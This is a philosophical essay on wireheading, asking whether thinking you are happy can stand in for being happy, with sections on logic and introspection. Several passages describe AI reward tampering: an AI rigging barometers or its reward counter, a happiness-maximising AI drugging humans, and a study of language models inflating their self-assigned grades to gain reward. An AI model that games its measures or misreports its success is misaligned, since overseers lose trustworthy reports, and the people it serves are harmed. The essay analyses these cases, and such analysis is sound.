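# Wireheading and the Difference Between Being Happy and Thinking You Are Happy

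## What wireheading is and how the argument runs

Wireheading means directly producing a sign of success without the success it normally indicates. The word first meant artificially stimulating the brain for pleasure, usually with an electric current to its reward centre, and the entry on the discussion site LessWrong still lists this meaning first. The entry then adds a wider meaning, which covers any method that yields "a form of counterfeit utility" by maximising a good feeling while failing to bring about what people value. Such cases interest philosophers of well-being. They also interest researchers who design artificial agents, because an agent guided by a measure of its own success may find a way to tamper with the measure.

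Almost everyone wants to be happy, and a person finds out whether she is happy by asking herself. If her own answer is all she has to go on, it can seem that a device that made her answer "yes" would give her what she wanted. Few people would accept this conclusion, but it is surprisingly hard to say which step of the argument they should reject.

### The word and its origin

In Larry Niven's novella *Death by Ecstasy*, set in 2123, police open a small apartment in Los Angeles and find a former asteroid miner, Owen Jennison, dead in an armchair. He has a month's growth of beard, and a cord runs from a small black cylinder in the top of his head to a wall socket. The cylinder is a droud, "a current addict's transformer", which stimulates the pleasure centres of the brain. Jennison has starved to death, even though the supermarket on the building's third floor sends food up to anyone who phones.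 The story's mystery is whether he did this to himself or somebody did it to him. SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025) attributes his grin to the current and describes him as smiling for weeks while he dies. Niven's narrator says he appears to grin because little more than dried skin covers his skull.

Pleasure is normally a sign that things are going well for a person, but Jennison felt it while he was starving. His grin, normally a sign of pleasure, was still there when the police arrived, although he no longer felt anything.

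Niven published the story in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 as "The Organleggers" and gave it the later title in a collection that year, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Organlegging*. The essay *Wireheading* derives the word from Niven's Known Space stories, which include this one. The *wirehead* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of hackers' slang, gives science-fiction slang for a brain-stimulation addict as the probable source. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, instead treat the word as shorthand for the 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains, as does AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles. Most likely, fiction supplied the word for an idea that came from the experiments, which by James Olds's own account owed a good deal to an electrode that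 missed its target.

The usual date of 1969 for the word "wirehead" is uncertain. In the message-board thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a reader who had browsed through Niven's 1969 story found only "current addiction" there, but found "wirehead" in his 1973 story "The Defenseless Dead". This is thin evidence, but it makes "by 1973" a safer date for Niven's use of the word. Another contributor remembered the word from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959) but gave no page.

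### Goals and indicators

A *goal* is what a person or agent wants for its own sake. An *indicator* is a sign that normally accompanies the goal, and they use it to tell whether they have reached the goal. Wireheading means producing the indicator directly, without reaching the goal.

Stuart Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* shows why "directly" needs a careful definition. Armstrong imagines an AI that controls the weather and has the task of raising air pressure. The AI wireheads if it rewrites its own reward counter, threatens the people who decide the score, takes over the world's barometers and sets them all to "high", or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in extra air. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a disaster, but it wouldn't be wireheading, because the pressure of the whole atmosphere would really rise. Armstrong therefore requires that the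 agent manipulate a *narrow* measurement channel, one much smaller than the thing it measures, so that the channel no longer measures the goal. He grants that the boundary is blurred, because if the domes grew until they merged into one around the planet, there would be no exact point at which the AI stopped wireheading.

He also holds that wireheading is "in the eye of the beholder". If high readings were all anyone had ever wanted, the AI with the domes would have done its job. This matters for happiness because people disagree about whether happiness is the thing being measured or the reading.

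### Three senses of happiness and four levels

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "happiness". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* distinguishes a state of mind from well-being, which is a life that goes well for the person who leads it. Calling someone happy in this second sense is a value judgement. You can say it of Genghis Khan if you think well-being consists in getting what you want, but not if you think a life of evildoing is impoverished.

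Happiness in the psychological sense is a state of mind, but philosophers disagree about which one. Some say it is *feeling*, either the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience or a broader emotional condition that is roughly the opposite of depression and anxiety. Others say it is *life satisfaction*, a favourable judgement of one's life as a whole. A person can have one without the other. For example, an artist who suffers a great deal but cares little about comfort may affirm her life wholeheartedly. Life satisfaction can also differ from well-being. The Encyclopedia's example is a cancer patient who is more satisfied with his life than he was before the diagnosis, because he now looks at it with more gratitude, yet believes he is worse off.

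*Hedonism* about well-being is the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly for the person living it. Desire theorists hold that well-being requires actually getting what you want, not just the experience of getting it. Objective list theorists think some things benefit a person whatever her attitude to them. A contented couch potato may be doing very well according to hedonists and even desire theorists, but Aristotelians would disagree, because they think living well means exercising human capacities.

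For the argument it helps to lay out a person's situation on four levels:

1. her circumstances, such as her health, her work and whether her friends really like her;
2. her feelings;
3. her belief about how happy she is;
4. her report of that belief, for example the number she ticks on a questionnaire.

Each level normally serves as an indicator of the one before it. Feelings respond to circumstances, beliefs to feelings, and reports to beliefs, but the links are loose. A person can feel cheerful on the morning that her firm goes bankrupt, if the news hasn't reached her. She can tell a colleague that she is fine when she believes nothing of the kind. (The link between feelings and beliefs is the contentious one.)

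Life satisfaction does not have its own level. Like the third level, it is a judgement, but about her life rather than her happiness. Someone who thinks that happiness is just life satisfaction can put that attitude at the second level in place of feelings. The argument then runs the same way, since one can still ask whether she might be wrong about how satisfied she is.

### The argument

1. I want to be happy.
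2. I can tell whether I am happy only by my own judgement.
3. If I judged that I was happy when I was not, I would notice no difference.
4. So thinking that I am happy is as good, for me, as being happy.
5. Someone could produce that belief in me directly, without the happiness that usually comes with it.
6. So, if the belief is easier to produce than the happiness, producing the belief is the better way to give me what I want.

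None of the premises is outlandish on its own. No instrument measures happiness, and a cheerful patient would be puzzled if a doctor told her that her scan showed she was miserable. Step 3 is nearly true by definition, because if I noticed that I was not happy, I would no longer judge that I was. Step 5 requires only some way to change what a person believes about herself, perhaps a drug or a very good hypnotist.

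The argument depends mainly on step 4, which follows only with the unstated premise that a difference I cannot notice makes no difference to how good things are for me. People rely on something like this premise when they say that what you don't know can't hurt you, but they reject it when they object to a betrayal that nobody will ever discover.

Steps 2 to 4 together make up the *substitution step*, which replaces something valued at one level with its indicator at the next. Nothing in them stops us from repeating the step. Other people can tell what I believe only from what I say and do, so for a benefactor, or a government that would like a happy population, my report is as good as my belief. Reports are easier to produce than beliefs, since the benefactor can pay me to tick the top box. I can also apply the step to my knowledge of my own mind. If I can tell whether I think I am happy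 only by judging what I think, then thinking that I think I am happy is as good as thinking I am happy. This repetition is the *regress*, and it has no obvious last stage.

The regress may also have begun before step 1. Suppose I originally wanted good friends. I can tell whether I have them only by how things seem to me, so merely seeming to have them would be as good, and pleasant feelings have now replaced friends.

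The argument in this form appears to have no single author, but related ideas are easier to find. One question raised on LessWrong is what wireheading would mean for people who base morality on human happiness. AISafety.info mentions thought experiments in which a powerful AI with the simple goal of making humans happy pumps them full of heroin. These cases concern feelings, while the argument above extends to beliefs and reports.

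### Why this is a paradox

In philosophy, a paradox is an argument whose premises seem true and whose steps seem sound, but whose conclusion seems absurd. At the fourth level, this argument's conclusion is that the best thing to do for a miserable woman is to get her to write "very happy" on a form. So either a premise is false, a step fails, or the conclusion is less absurd than it seems.

Most people would like to stop somewhere in the argument, but the resemblance between its steps makes that awkward. A hedonist stops at feelings. She agrees that a change in circumstances does no harm if it never affects anyone's experience, but she denies that believing she feels pleasure is worth anything without the pleasure. If she accepted the first step because she couldn't have told the difference, the same reason seems to support replacing the pleasure with the belief, so she needs a different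 reason. She could say that pleasure is good because of how it feels and that a belief need not feel like anything, but this assumes that how she feels and how she thinks she feels are separate. Someone who rejects the first step, and insists on real friends and real achievements, avoids this problem but has to explain why a difference she could never detect should matter to how her life goes.

### Two readings

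Two different complaints about wireheading often travel together under the one name.

On the first reading, happiness is the indicator and the goal is something in the world. AISafety.info describes a counter in the agent's head that determines how satisfied it is. If something turns the counter up directly, the agent becomes very satisfied although it has achieved none of its goals. On this reading, Jennison's misfortune is that he starved while feeling wonderful. The same complaint applies to the civilisation that LessWrong describes, where robots feed and maintain a population of blissful wireheads who have no art, love or scientific discovery. It is also the usual complaint against the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine. In the version given in Simon Fraser University's *Principle of Utility*, the machine would give you the experience of writing a great novel while you floated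 in a tank. In an argument he calls speculative, Brian Tomasik suggests that an agent whose goals concern the external world may choose not to wirehead if it is clever enough to see that doing so would be worse by its present values.

On the second reading, happiness is the goal, and the belief or report that one is happy is the indicator. A wirehead who really feels pleasure therefore has what he wanted, though he got it in an unusual way. The essay *Wireheading* opens with a remark by the Dalai Lama, who told a neuroscience congress in 2005 that he would be the first patient for a riskless electrode that freed people of negative emotions. He added the condition that it leave intelligence and the critical mind unimpaired, so he is not a pure hedonist.

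A wirehead with real pleasure therefore fails only on the first reading, because he lacks the worldly goods that happiness might indicate. A person who merely believes or says that he is happy fails on both readings, because he lacks the happiness as well as those goods.

"With real pleasure" is a stipulation, and actual electrodes may not produce real pleasure. Being driven to seek something (*wanting*) is distinct from enjoying it (*liking*), and *Are wireheads happy?* warns that a person might go to great trouble to get the implant and end up with only a fierce desire to keep the current on. Such a person also fails on both readings. Onlookers who took his eagerness as a sign of pleasure would be relying on another indicator that no longer tracks its goal.

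Keeping the readings apart also prevents the argument from changing the meaning of "happy" partway through. "I want to be happy" is most convincing when "happy" means well-being, because nearly everybody wants their life to go well. The next premise, "I can tell only by my own judgement", is more convincing about a state of mind. If my well-being depends on my circumstances, my judgement is not the only test of it, since a bank statement could show that I am doing worse than I think. An argument that starts with well-being and continues with a state of mind establishes nothing. The second reading avoids this problem by using "happy" to mean the state of mind throughout. It doesn't require hedonism either, since a person can want to be happy for its own sake and want other things as well. These points don't refute this version of the argument, which is the harder of the two to answer.

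*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) studies a close parallel to the second reading in models that evaluate their own work. If a model's grade for itself also sets its reward, it can wirehead at the level of the report, getting more reward by grading more generously without doing better work. Africa and Ting set out formal conditions under which controlling the reward channel strictly beats putting effort into the task.

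### An invented example with prices

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a woman scores 6 out of 10 on all four levels. Raising her feeling by one point takes 10 units of money or effort. It also raises her belief and her report by a point each, because she notices the improvement and mentions it. Raising only her belief by a point takes 3 units, and raising only her report by a point takes 1. A friend has 20 units to use on her. He chooses one level as his target and uses only as many units as he needs to get the highest score he can on that level.

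| Target | Purchase | Circumstances | Feelings | Belief | Report | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings | 2 points for 20 units | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Belief | 4 points for 12 units | 6 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Report | 4 points for 4 units | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 16 |

In this example the friend can't buy better circumstances, which stay at 6, so on the first reading he wastes his money whatever he does. On the second reading, he helps her only when he aims at feelings. Yet that purchase looks worst by the score he is watching. It uses the whole budget and gets her to 8, while the other two reach full marks with money left over but don't change how she feels.

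The friend who aims at belief need not object to improving her feelings. With 19 units, he could have raised her feelings by one point, which would also have brought her belief to 7, and then raised her belief alone by three points. She would have ended with the maximum of 10 for belief and a 7 for feelings. By his standard, this is no better than the 12-unit option, and it uses 7 more units, so he has no reason to choose it.

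Before he spent anything, her report matched her feelings exactly, with both at 6. They still match if he buys feelings, but her report is wrong by four points if he buys reports. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Armstrong counts every case of wireheading as an instance of Goodhart's law, but not every instance of the law as wireheading. A school that teaches to the test is also chasing a proxy, but its pupils still learn something and nobody has seized control of the marking.

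## Logical analysis: can being happy consist in thinking you are happy?

The friend who spent 12 units on a woman's belief and nothing on her feelings can reply that he left nothing out, because happiness is just the perception of happiness. Many people would agree with him, and even the makers of a happiness scanner would have to calibrate it against what people told them. If he is right, then thinking that I am happy is as good for me as being happy (step 4 of the argument), because the two are the same thing.

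His slogan could mean several things, though, and most of them don't help his case. Let H stand for "I am happy" and BH for "I believe I am happy", where "happy" refers to a state of mind, not well-being.

### Two conditionals and an identity

*Infallibility* about happiness is the claim that if BH, then H, so nobody believes she is happy when she isn't. *Self-intimation* is the converse claim that if H, then BH, so nobody is happy without believing it. Some philosophers state self-intimation with "knows" instead of "believes", which makes the claim stronger. Each claim rules out one of the four possible combinations of being happy or not and believing it or not.

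| Situation | Infallibility | Self-intimation |
|---|---|---|
| Happy and believes it | allows it | allows it |
| Happy but does not believe it | allows it | rules it out |
| Not happy but believes she is | rules it out | allows it |
| Not happy and does not believe she is | allows it | allows it |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* points out that self-intimation and infallibility could each be true without the other. Suppose a woman is happy in her garden all afternoon but never thinks about whether she is happy. She is a counterexample to self-intimation but not to infallibility, because she has made no mistake. Suppose instead that she always notices when she is happy, but also thinks she is happy at parties where she is merely drunk. This is a counterexample to infallibility but not to self-intimation. A defender of self-intimation can answer the garden case by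 weakening the claim. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm limited it to people who reflect on whether they are in the state in question, and the woman in the garden would presumably say she was happy if someone asked.

Not believing that you are happy is also different from believing that you are not. If a woman believes she is not happy, infallibility about happiness doesn't imply that she is right, but self-intimation does, provided her beliefs don't contradict each other. By self-intimation, if she were happy, she would believe she was. Since she believes she is not happy, she doesn't also believe that she is, so she isn't happy.

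Infallibility would make wireheading impossible, even though it seems to support the friend's position. Step 3 of the argument supposes that I judge I am happy when I am not, and in step 5 someone produces the belief without the happiness. Neither can happen if infallibility is true. Stuart Armstrong's weather AI could cheat with its little domes only because a barometer can read "high" when the pressure of the whole atmosphere is low. Similarly, the friend could raise the woman's belief to 10 and leave her feelings at 6 only because her belief could be wrong.

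The premises of the argument support something weaker than infallibility. Philosophers sometimes call a belief *indubitable* if the believer can have no grounds for rejecting it, and my belief might be called this because I would notice no difference. They sometimes call a belief *incorrigible* if nobody else can have grounds for correcting it, and the lack of an instrument that measures happiness is a reason to apply this term too. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a belief can have either feature and still be false, so the argument needs a further premise to get from "nothing could show that I was wrong" to "I was right".

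Even people who accept infallibility usually restrict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* describes Kate, who believes on her therapist's word that she resents her mother. The therapist is mistaken, and so is Kate. Defenders of infallibility can reply that they meant only beliefs formed by introspection, that is, by the special way a person has of knowing her own mind. But a hypnotist's suggestion isn't introspection either. Someone who accepts the restricted claim can therefore still say that the hypnotist's subject is wrong about her own happiness. (Philosophers and psychologists now almost uniformly reject the restricted claim too, according to the Internet Encyclopedia.)

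Infallibility and self-intimation together give "H if and only if BH". Happiness and the belief that you are happy would then always occur together, but they could still be two things. A triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, yet these are different properties. I might believe that I am happy *because* I am, just as a perfect thermometer shows 20 degrees because the room is at 20 degrees. The friend needs the stronger claim that being happy consists in believing that you are happy, so that H and BH are the same thing.

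### What would the belief be about?

If being happy is believing that I am happy, it is fair to ask what I believe. The friend's answer lets us replace "I am happy" with "I believe that I am happy" wherever it occurs, including inside the belief:

- H is BH;
- so H is BBH, the belief that I believe that I am happy;
- so H is BBBH, and so on.

However long we continue, there is still an H at the end waiting for an explanation.

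Boghossian and Velleman (1989), in *Colour as a Secondary Quality*, made this objection to the theory that the redness we see in a tomato is a disposition to look red in standard conditions. They accept that some circular statements are harmless. If you ask who Sam is and are told that he is the father of Sam's children, you still can't identify him, but the answer may be true and you have learned that he has children. "The father of Sam's father" is worse, because nobody can be his own grandfather. They think the theory of redness is like the second answer. To look red, a tomato would have to look disposed to look red, and so to look disposed to look disposed to look red, and so on, without ever looking red as opposed to blue.

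The friend has the same trouble telling happiness from sadness. If being happy is believing that you are happy, then presumably being sad is believing that you are sad, and being bored is believing that you are bored. Each is just the state of believing you are in it, so only their names differ.

He might reply that "happy" has two meanings in his definition. Perhaps the belief is about something else, such as having pleasant feelings, which we can call being happy\*. Being happy would then be believing that you are happy\*. Boghossian and Velleman consider the same move for colour, with a second property that they call red\*, and their objection applies here too. This definition isn't circular, but it doesn't guarantee that the belief is true. The hypnotist's subject believes that she has pleasant feelings but has none. Even if we call her happy, she is mistaken about her feelings, and she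 might reasonably have preferred to be happy\*.

Byrne and Hilbert, in *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?*, have a good reply to the circularity argument, however. They argue that a circular identity statement need not be false or trivial, and that the substitutions are less damaging than they look. Suppose Tom thinks the man next door is friendly but doesn't know that the man is a tax inspector. Tom thinks that a tax inspector is friendly in the sense that there is a tax inspector whom he thinks friendly, but not in the sense that he would put it that way himself.

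If we report a person's belief in her own terms, we can't swap H for BH inside it, so the regress doesn't start. If we report it more loosely, we can make every substitution, but each line of the regress describes the same belief about the same property. A man looking at a fire truck can see that it is red without working through an infinite series of appearances.

This seems right about the logic, so substitution alone doesn't refute the claim that H is BH. But Byrne and Hilbert also grant that a circular statement can't explain what redness is to someone who has no idea, and the friend wanted his slogan to explain what happiness is. When asked what it is apart from the belief, he could point to some happy people, as the theorist of colour can point to fire trucks. But if he picks them out by how they feel, he has conceded that there is a feeling as well as a belief. If he insists that there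 is only the belief, then it is the belief that one has that very belief. Such a belief would be true whenever anyone held it, like the thought "I am having this thought", but holding it would be no more cheering than having that thought, so step 1 of the argument, that I want to be happy, would no longer be plausible.

A related objection comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that if whatever seems right to me is right, then we can't talk about "right" here. The philosopher D. M. Armstrong put it this way: "If you can't be wrong, then you can't be right either." This is too strong, because when I think that I am thinking, I can't be wrong, and yet I am right. But I am right because some thinking is going on, and I can explain what thinking is without mentioning beliefs about thinking. The friend has no explanation of happiness that leaves out beliefs about happiness.

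### Both true or both false

Suppose the friend stops trying to say what happiness is but keeps "H if and only if BH" as a test for who has it. Anna and Bea have the same circumstances and feelings, but Anna believes that she is happy and Bea has not made up her mind. Both sides of the test will be true of Bea if she decides that she is happy, and false if she decides that she isn't. The biconditional holds either way, so it can't help her decide.

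The sentence "This sentence is true" has a similar problem. Unlike "This sentence is false", it doesn't lead to a contradiction, but nothing settles whether it is true. If we suppose it is true, then it is true, and if we suppose it is false, then it is false. The comparison with happiness isn't exact, because there may be an independent fact about what Bea believes. An observer who knew that fact could use the test to work out whether she was happy. But he would first need to know which of her beliefs was the belief that she was *happy*, and for that he would need to know what happiness was.

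Logicians can break a tie of this kind for one sort of idealised believer. In Raymond Smullyan's book of logic puzzles, *Forever Undecided*, a doctor tells a man with rheumatism that a certain cure will work if he believes it will. The man trusts the doctor but has no evidence that he will ever believe the cure will work. Smullyan assumes that the man believes every truth of propositional logic and everything that follows from his beliefs. If he believes something, he also believes that he believes it, and he knows all this about himself. He is on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and a native tells him that if he ever believes the native is a knight, the cure will work.

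The puzzle also works with happiness in place of the cure. A woman who reasons in this way accepts infallibility about her own happiness, and the native tells her that if she ever believes he is a knight, she is happy. She reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he said, and I will also believe that I believe he is a knight. From these two beliefs I will conclude that I am happy.
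2. By infallibility, if I believe that I am happy, I am. So if I ever believe that he is a knight, I am happy.
3. That is exactly what he said, so he is a knight.
4. Now I do believe that he is a knight. So, by 2, I am happy.

This is the reasoning behind Löb's theorem, which M. H. Löb proved about formal systems of mathematics. The logician Leon Henkin had asked whether a sentence equivalent to the statement that it is provable is in fact provable. In systems of the relevant kind it is, although it might seem that the sentence could equally well be false and unprovable.

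The woman has now concluded that she is happy without consulting her feelings, and if infallibility is true, she is happy. If she had accepted infallibility about misery, and another native had made the corresponding remark, she would have proved by the same four steps that she was miserable. Her conclusion therefore depends on whether she started with "happy" or "miserable". If she accepts infallibility about both and knows that nobody can be happy and miserable at once, she ends up contradicting herself. Smullyan calls a reasoner "conceited" if he believes that he is infallible about everything. On an island where some native will make such a remark about any proposition you like, a conceited reasoner of this kind will come to believe every proposition.

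### Giving the belief something to be about

The circularity disappears if happiness is a favourable judgement about something other than happiness. Suppose being happy is judging that you have most of the things you wanted from life. That judgement is about things such as your job, your children and your garden, and we can explain what it means without mentioning happiness.

Changing what the judgement is about isn't quite enough, though. *Subjectivism* about welfare is the view that something contributes to a person's welfare if and only if she has a certain favourable attitude to it. According to *Desire versus judgment subjectivism about welfare* (2022), Dale Dorsey takes this attitude to be a judgement that the thing is *good for her*, while others take it to be a desire. The judgement may be about playing the piano, but it still includes the idea of being "good for her", which the theory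 is meant to explain. A life-satisfaction theorist faces the same danger if the favourable judgement is "mine is a happy life", so "my life meets my standards" is a safer choice.

Eden Lin and Anthony Kelley object to Dorsey with cases in which people allegedly have positive welfare without judging that anything is good for them. Like the case of the happy gardener, these cases count against the conditional that if something is good for a person, that person judges it to be good for them. The 2022 paper replies on Dorsey's behalf that such judgements are part of a typical desire, which would bring the two kinds of subjectivism closer together.

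A life-satisfaction theory therefore avoids the circularity, but a hypnotist could still make someone judge her life favourably. By the theory's definition, she would then really be happy, though badly misinformed about her job and her children. Whether that kind of happiness is worth having is a question about value.

The friend could also compare happiness to money. A banknote is money partly because people believe it is, so believing in something can sometimes help to make it real. Here too the belief has a definite content, which is roughly that shops will take the note and that it will settle a debt. One person's belief is also not enough, since a shop won't take board game notes just because a customer believes they are money. If the friend thinks happiness is like this, he has to say what, besides the person's own belief that he is happy, corresponds to shops taking the note.

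The belief might also help to cause happiness, as the rheumatic man's belief cured him. A woman who becomes convinced that she is happy may well cheer up, and if this happened every time, infallibility would be true. But her cheerfulness would still be an effect of the belief, and if the effect ever failed to follow, she would have the belief without the happiness.

### A regress of value needs no identity

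None of this refutes the argument from the first section, because that argument doesn't depend on the claim that being happy *is* thinking you are happy. Its substitution step relies on the principle that if you couldn't tell the difference between having something and having only its usual sign, the sign has as much value for you as the thing. Someone can accept that a forged painting isn't the original and still say it is just as good for her, since she will never know.

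There are two regresses. In the regress of definition, we ask what "happy" means, and each answer contains the word again. Each answer therefore depends on the next, and if the series never ends, we have no definition. In the regress of value, every stage is intelligible. Feeling cheerful, believing that you feel cheerful, and believing that you believe it are three different conditions, and the principle takes us from each to the next for the same reason. The problem with this regress is that it leads to a conclusion we didn't want to accept.

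The friend can't use both arguments for the same step. If H is BH, he hasn't replaced anything and needs no principle to justify doing so. But when he says that the woman couldn't tell the difference between H and BH, he concedes that they differ.

To stop the regress of value, we need a reason that applies at one level but not at the next. "She would never find out" applies at every level, so it can't stop the regress. It also isn't enough that beliefs are easier to produce than feelings, because reports are easier still. The hedonist stops at feelings because a belief need not feel like anything, which is the right kind of reason. Insisting on real friends is also the right kind of reason, but it doesn't help someone who has already let feelings replace them.

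The principle itself has a weakness. Suppose a dial controls how pleasant a woman's day is, with 100 settings so finely spaced that she can't tell any setting from the next. The principle implies that settings she can't tell apart are equally good for her, so 99 is as good as 100, 98 is as good as 99, and so on down to 1. It follows that setting 1 is as good as setting 100. But she can easily tell those two apart, and she hates setting 1. So some differences she can't notice must matter to how good her life is, even if nothing matters except how she feels.

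The friend can repair the principle by limiting it to differences that she could never notice, even by indirect comparison. The dial is then no longer a counterexample, since she could find out that 99 was worse than 100 by comparing each with a third, much lower setting. The repaired principle still covers a false belief that a hypnotist keeps in place for life. But it needs a separate defence, because she can no longer rely on "what you can't notice can't matter" as a general truth.

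### Beliefs about beliefs

The regress seemed to have no last stage because we can always put another "I believe that" in front. Two rules would limit the regress. Smullyan calls a reasoner *normal* if, whenever he believes something, he believes that he believes it (if Bp, then BBp). He calls a reasoner *stable* if the converse holds (if BBp, then Bp).

These are self-intimation and infallibility again, applied to a person's knowledge of her beliefs rather than of her happiness. Neither is a law of logic. A man who tells himself every morning that he is convinced his marriage is happy, but otherwise behaves like someone who thinks it isn't, may be an example of instability. He believes that he believes it, but perhaps he doesn't believe it. Smullyan finds instability strange, though stability requires much less than never being wrong. A consistent reasoner of the kind to which Löb's theorem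 applies may be stable, but he can't believe that he is.

If a woman is both normal and stable, then BH and BBH are either both true or both false. The same rules applied to BH show that BBH and BBBH also stand or fall together, and so on upwards. All the higher levels collapse into her first belief. Nobody could give her the belief that she believes she is happy without giving her the belief that she is happy, so a benefactor has nothing to gain by aiming higher. (Reports don't collapse in this way, because she can say things that she doesn't believe.)

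The first belief, however, doesn't imply happiness. Suppose that the woman whose friend raised her belief to 10 and left her feelings at 6 is normal and stable. She believes that she is very happy, she believes that she believes it, and all her beliefs about her own beliefs are true, but her feelings are still at 6. Both rules start from a belief and end with a belief, so we can't use them to derive H from BH.

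One argument for normality doesn't carry over to feelings. It starts from G. E. Moore's puzzle about sentences such as "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining". Such a sentence could be true, but something is wrong with asserting it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sydney Shoemaker argued that a rational person who has a belief can avoid such combinations, and concluded that a rational person who believes something also believes that they believe it. If he is right, a rational woman who believes that she is happy also believes that she believes it. But his argument applies only to someone who already has a belief, and the woman in the garden, who was happy all afternoon and never thought about it, hadn't formed the belief that she was happy.

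## Introspection: why reflection does not easily stop the regress

Suppose a neighbour asks the woman in the garden whether she is really happy. She considers how she feels and says yes. She now has a belief about her happiness that she lacked all afternoon. If the neighbour asks how she knows this belief is right, she can only consider her feelings again. That gives her a second judgement, which could be wrong in the same way as the first.

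The central difficulty with introspection is that whenever I try to compare my belief about my happiness with the happiness itself, I end up with another belief. A second look can still catch a slip. Perhaps the woman said yes out of politeness and, on reflection, finds that her back hurts and she is bored. But if something distorts both looks, they will agree and both be wrong. Similarly, someone who suspects that there is a little dome of extra air around a barometer can't find out by reading the same barometer twice.

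Examining her happiness may also change it. John Stuart Mill thought that people stop being happy when they ask themselves whether they are. Skidelsky, in *What can we learn from happiness surveys?*, quotes him as a warning to researchers who want people to report their happiness at regular intervals. If Mill is right, the woman was happy until her neighbour spoke, and her "yes" was false by the time she said it.

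### Frank's retreat

A natural response to doubt is to claim less. In *An Epistemological Nightmare* (Smullyan, 1982), a man named Frank tries this. An eye doctor has just cured him of a disorder that made him see colours wrongly. He then visits an "experimental epistemologist", who holds up a book and asks what colour it is. Now cautious, Frank says only that it seems red to him. The epistemologist tells Frank that he is wrong. The epistemologist has built a machine that scans every nerve cell in Frank's brain, and according to its dials the book does not seem red to Frank.

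Frank retreats to saying that it seems to him that the book seems red, and when this turns out to be false too, he adds another "seems". He tries "I believe that this book is red" and then "I believe that I believe that the book is red", with no more success. At the end of the conversation he asks what colour the book is, and the epistemologist tells him it is red, a correct answer that Frank had never given.

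People make the same retreat about happiness. A woman who doubts whether she is happy may fall back on "well, I think I am". She is now making a claim about her beliefs instead of her feelings, which sounds safer, but she could be wrong about her beliefs too.

Oddly, none of this gives Frank a false belief. If "I believe that I believe the book is red" is false, then he doesn't believe "I believe the book is red", so he isn't mistaken about it. The same reasoning applies at every level above. Months later, Frank objects that he must have had at least one false belief, since the book was red and he didn't believe it was. But he may have had no belief either way, just as the epistemologist has none about life on Jupiter. The readings also fit the rule of stability in Smullyan's logic puzzles, under which a reasoner who doesn't believe something doesn't believe that he believes it, and so on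 upwards.

Only Frank's reports are wrong, then, and a defender of infallibility can accept everything the epistemologist tells Frank. A psychiatrist Frank consults describes a more threatening case. He once knew a Christian Scientist who groaned with a raging toothache but said he felt no pain, because pain is an illusion. The psychiatrist is sure the man wasn't lying. If he's right, the man was in pain but believed he wasn't, and self-intimation is false of pain. But it isn't clear that the man believed this about his own tooth. He was drawing a consequence from a general doctrine, as Kate took her therapist's word about her resentment, and his groans may be better evidence than his words of what he believed about the tooth.

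The psychiatrist thinks the machine was right about Frank, because a man who believed a book was red would say "it's red", and Frank's timid wording showed that he still distrusted his eyes. His doubt then spread from his eyesight to his beliefs about his beliefs. This diagnosis relies on Frank's history and his choice of words, which anyone could check. Relying on the machine for everything is less attractive. The epistemologist consults it even to find out whether he is frightened, and he falls into a long quandary when its dials indicate that the best thing he can do is stop trusting it.

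### Two coffee tasters

The philosopher Daniel Dennett casts doubt on introspection without appealing to a machine. In *Quining Qualia* (1988), he attacks the idea of *qualia*, philosophers' term for the ways things seem to us, such as how milk tastes or how it looks at sunset. He accepts that conscious experience is real, but denies that it has properties that are private, independent of our reactions and directly known to us.

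Two of his characters, Chase and Sanborn, are coffee tasters at Maxwell House, responsible for keeping the flavour the same from year to year. Both loved the coffee when they started about six years ago, but neither likes it now. Chase says it tastes the same as always, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says his standards haven't changed, but the coffee tastes different to him because something has gone wrong with his taste buds or some other part of his perceptual machinery.

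Either man could be wrong. The taste may have changed for Chase too slowly for him to notice, which would put him in the position Sanborn describes. Sanborn may be misremembering the old taste because his standards have changed, just as people who return to their old classroom find the desks smaller than they remember. Or both the taste and the standards may have changed a little.

Tests would help somewhat. If Chase can't recognise a coffee that he sipped a few minutes earlier, there is little reason to trust his claim about how coffee tasted six years ago, and a physiologist might find a fault early in Sanborn's taste pathways. But tests of what the men say or do measure the combined result of the taste and the reaction to it, so they can't tell a small change in one from a small change in the other. Introspection does no better, because "it tastes the same to me" is also a product of both.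 Dennett adds that even a complete account of Chase's brain might show that his memory had adjusted to a change in his taste buds without showing whether the adjustment restored the old taste or only altered his recollection of it.

The same problem arises for a woman who rated her happiness a 6 ten years ago and rates it an 8 today. She may feel better, or she may now require less for an 8. She can't settle this by remembering how a 6 used to feel, because she judges the memory by today's standards. A benefactor who wanted to raise her score could have changed either her feelings or her standards. If happiness is her goal, only the change in feelings would have helped her, but she can't tell which of the two he changed.

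Chase does know, however, that he used to like the coffee and now doesn't, and Dennett grants that he is on firm ground about this. If pleasure consists in liking an experience, Chase knows that he has lost a pleasure, whichever account of the taste is true. Chase's wife tells him that adding the dislike changes the experience. Another of Dennett's characters, an experienced beer drinker, agrees with her. He says that if his first sip had tasted as beer does to him now, he would have loved it at once and never had to acquire the taste.

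If they are right, there is no separate taste underneath the liking. That counts against qualia as Dennett defines them, but it makes things easier for someone who only wants to know whether she is enjoying herself. She can still be wrong, because liking something is different from believing that you like it. A man who has paid a lot for a rare coffee may be convinced that he is enjoying it when he mildly dislikes it.

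### Feelings that escape notice

The philosopher Daniel Haybron thinks that mistakes about our own feelings may be serious and common. In *Do we know how happy we are?*, he calls this "affective ignorance" and argues that a mood can greatly affect the quality of our experience even when we can't detect it.

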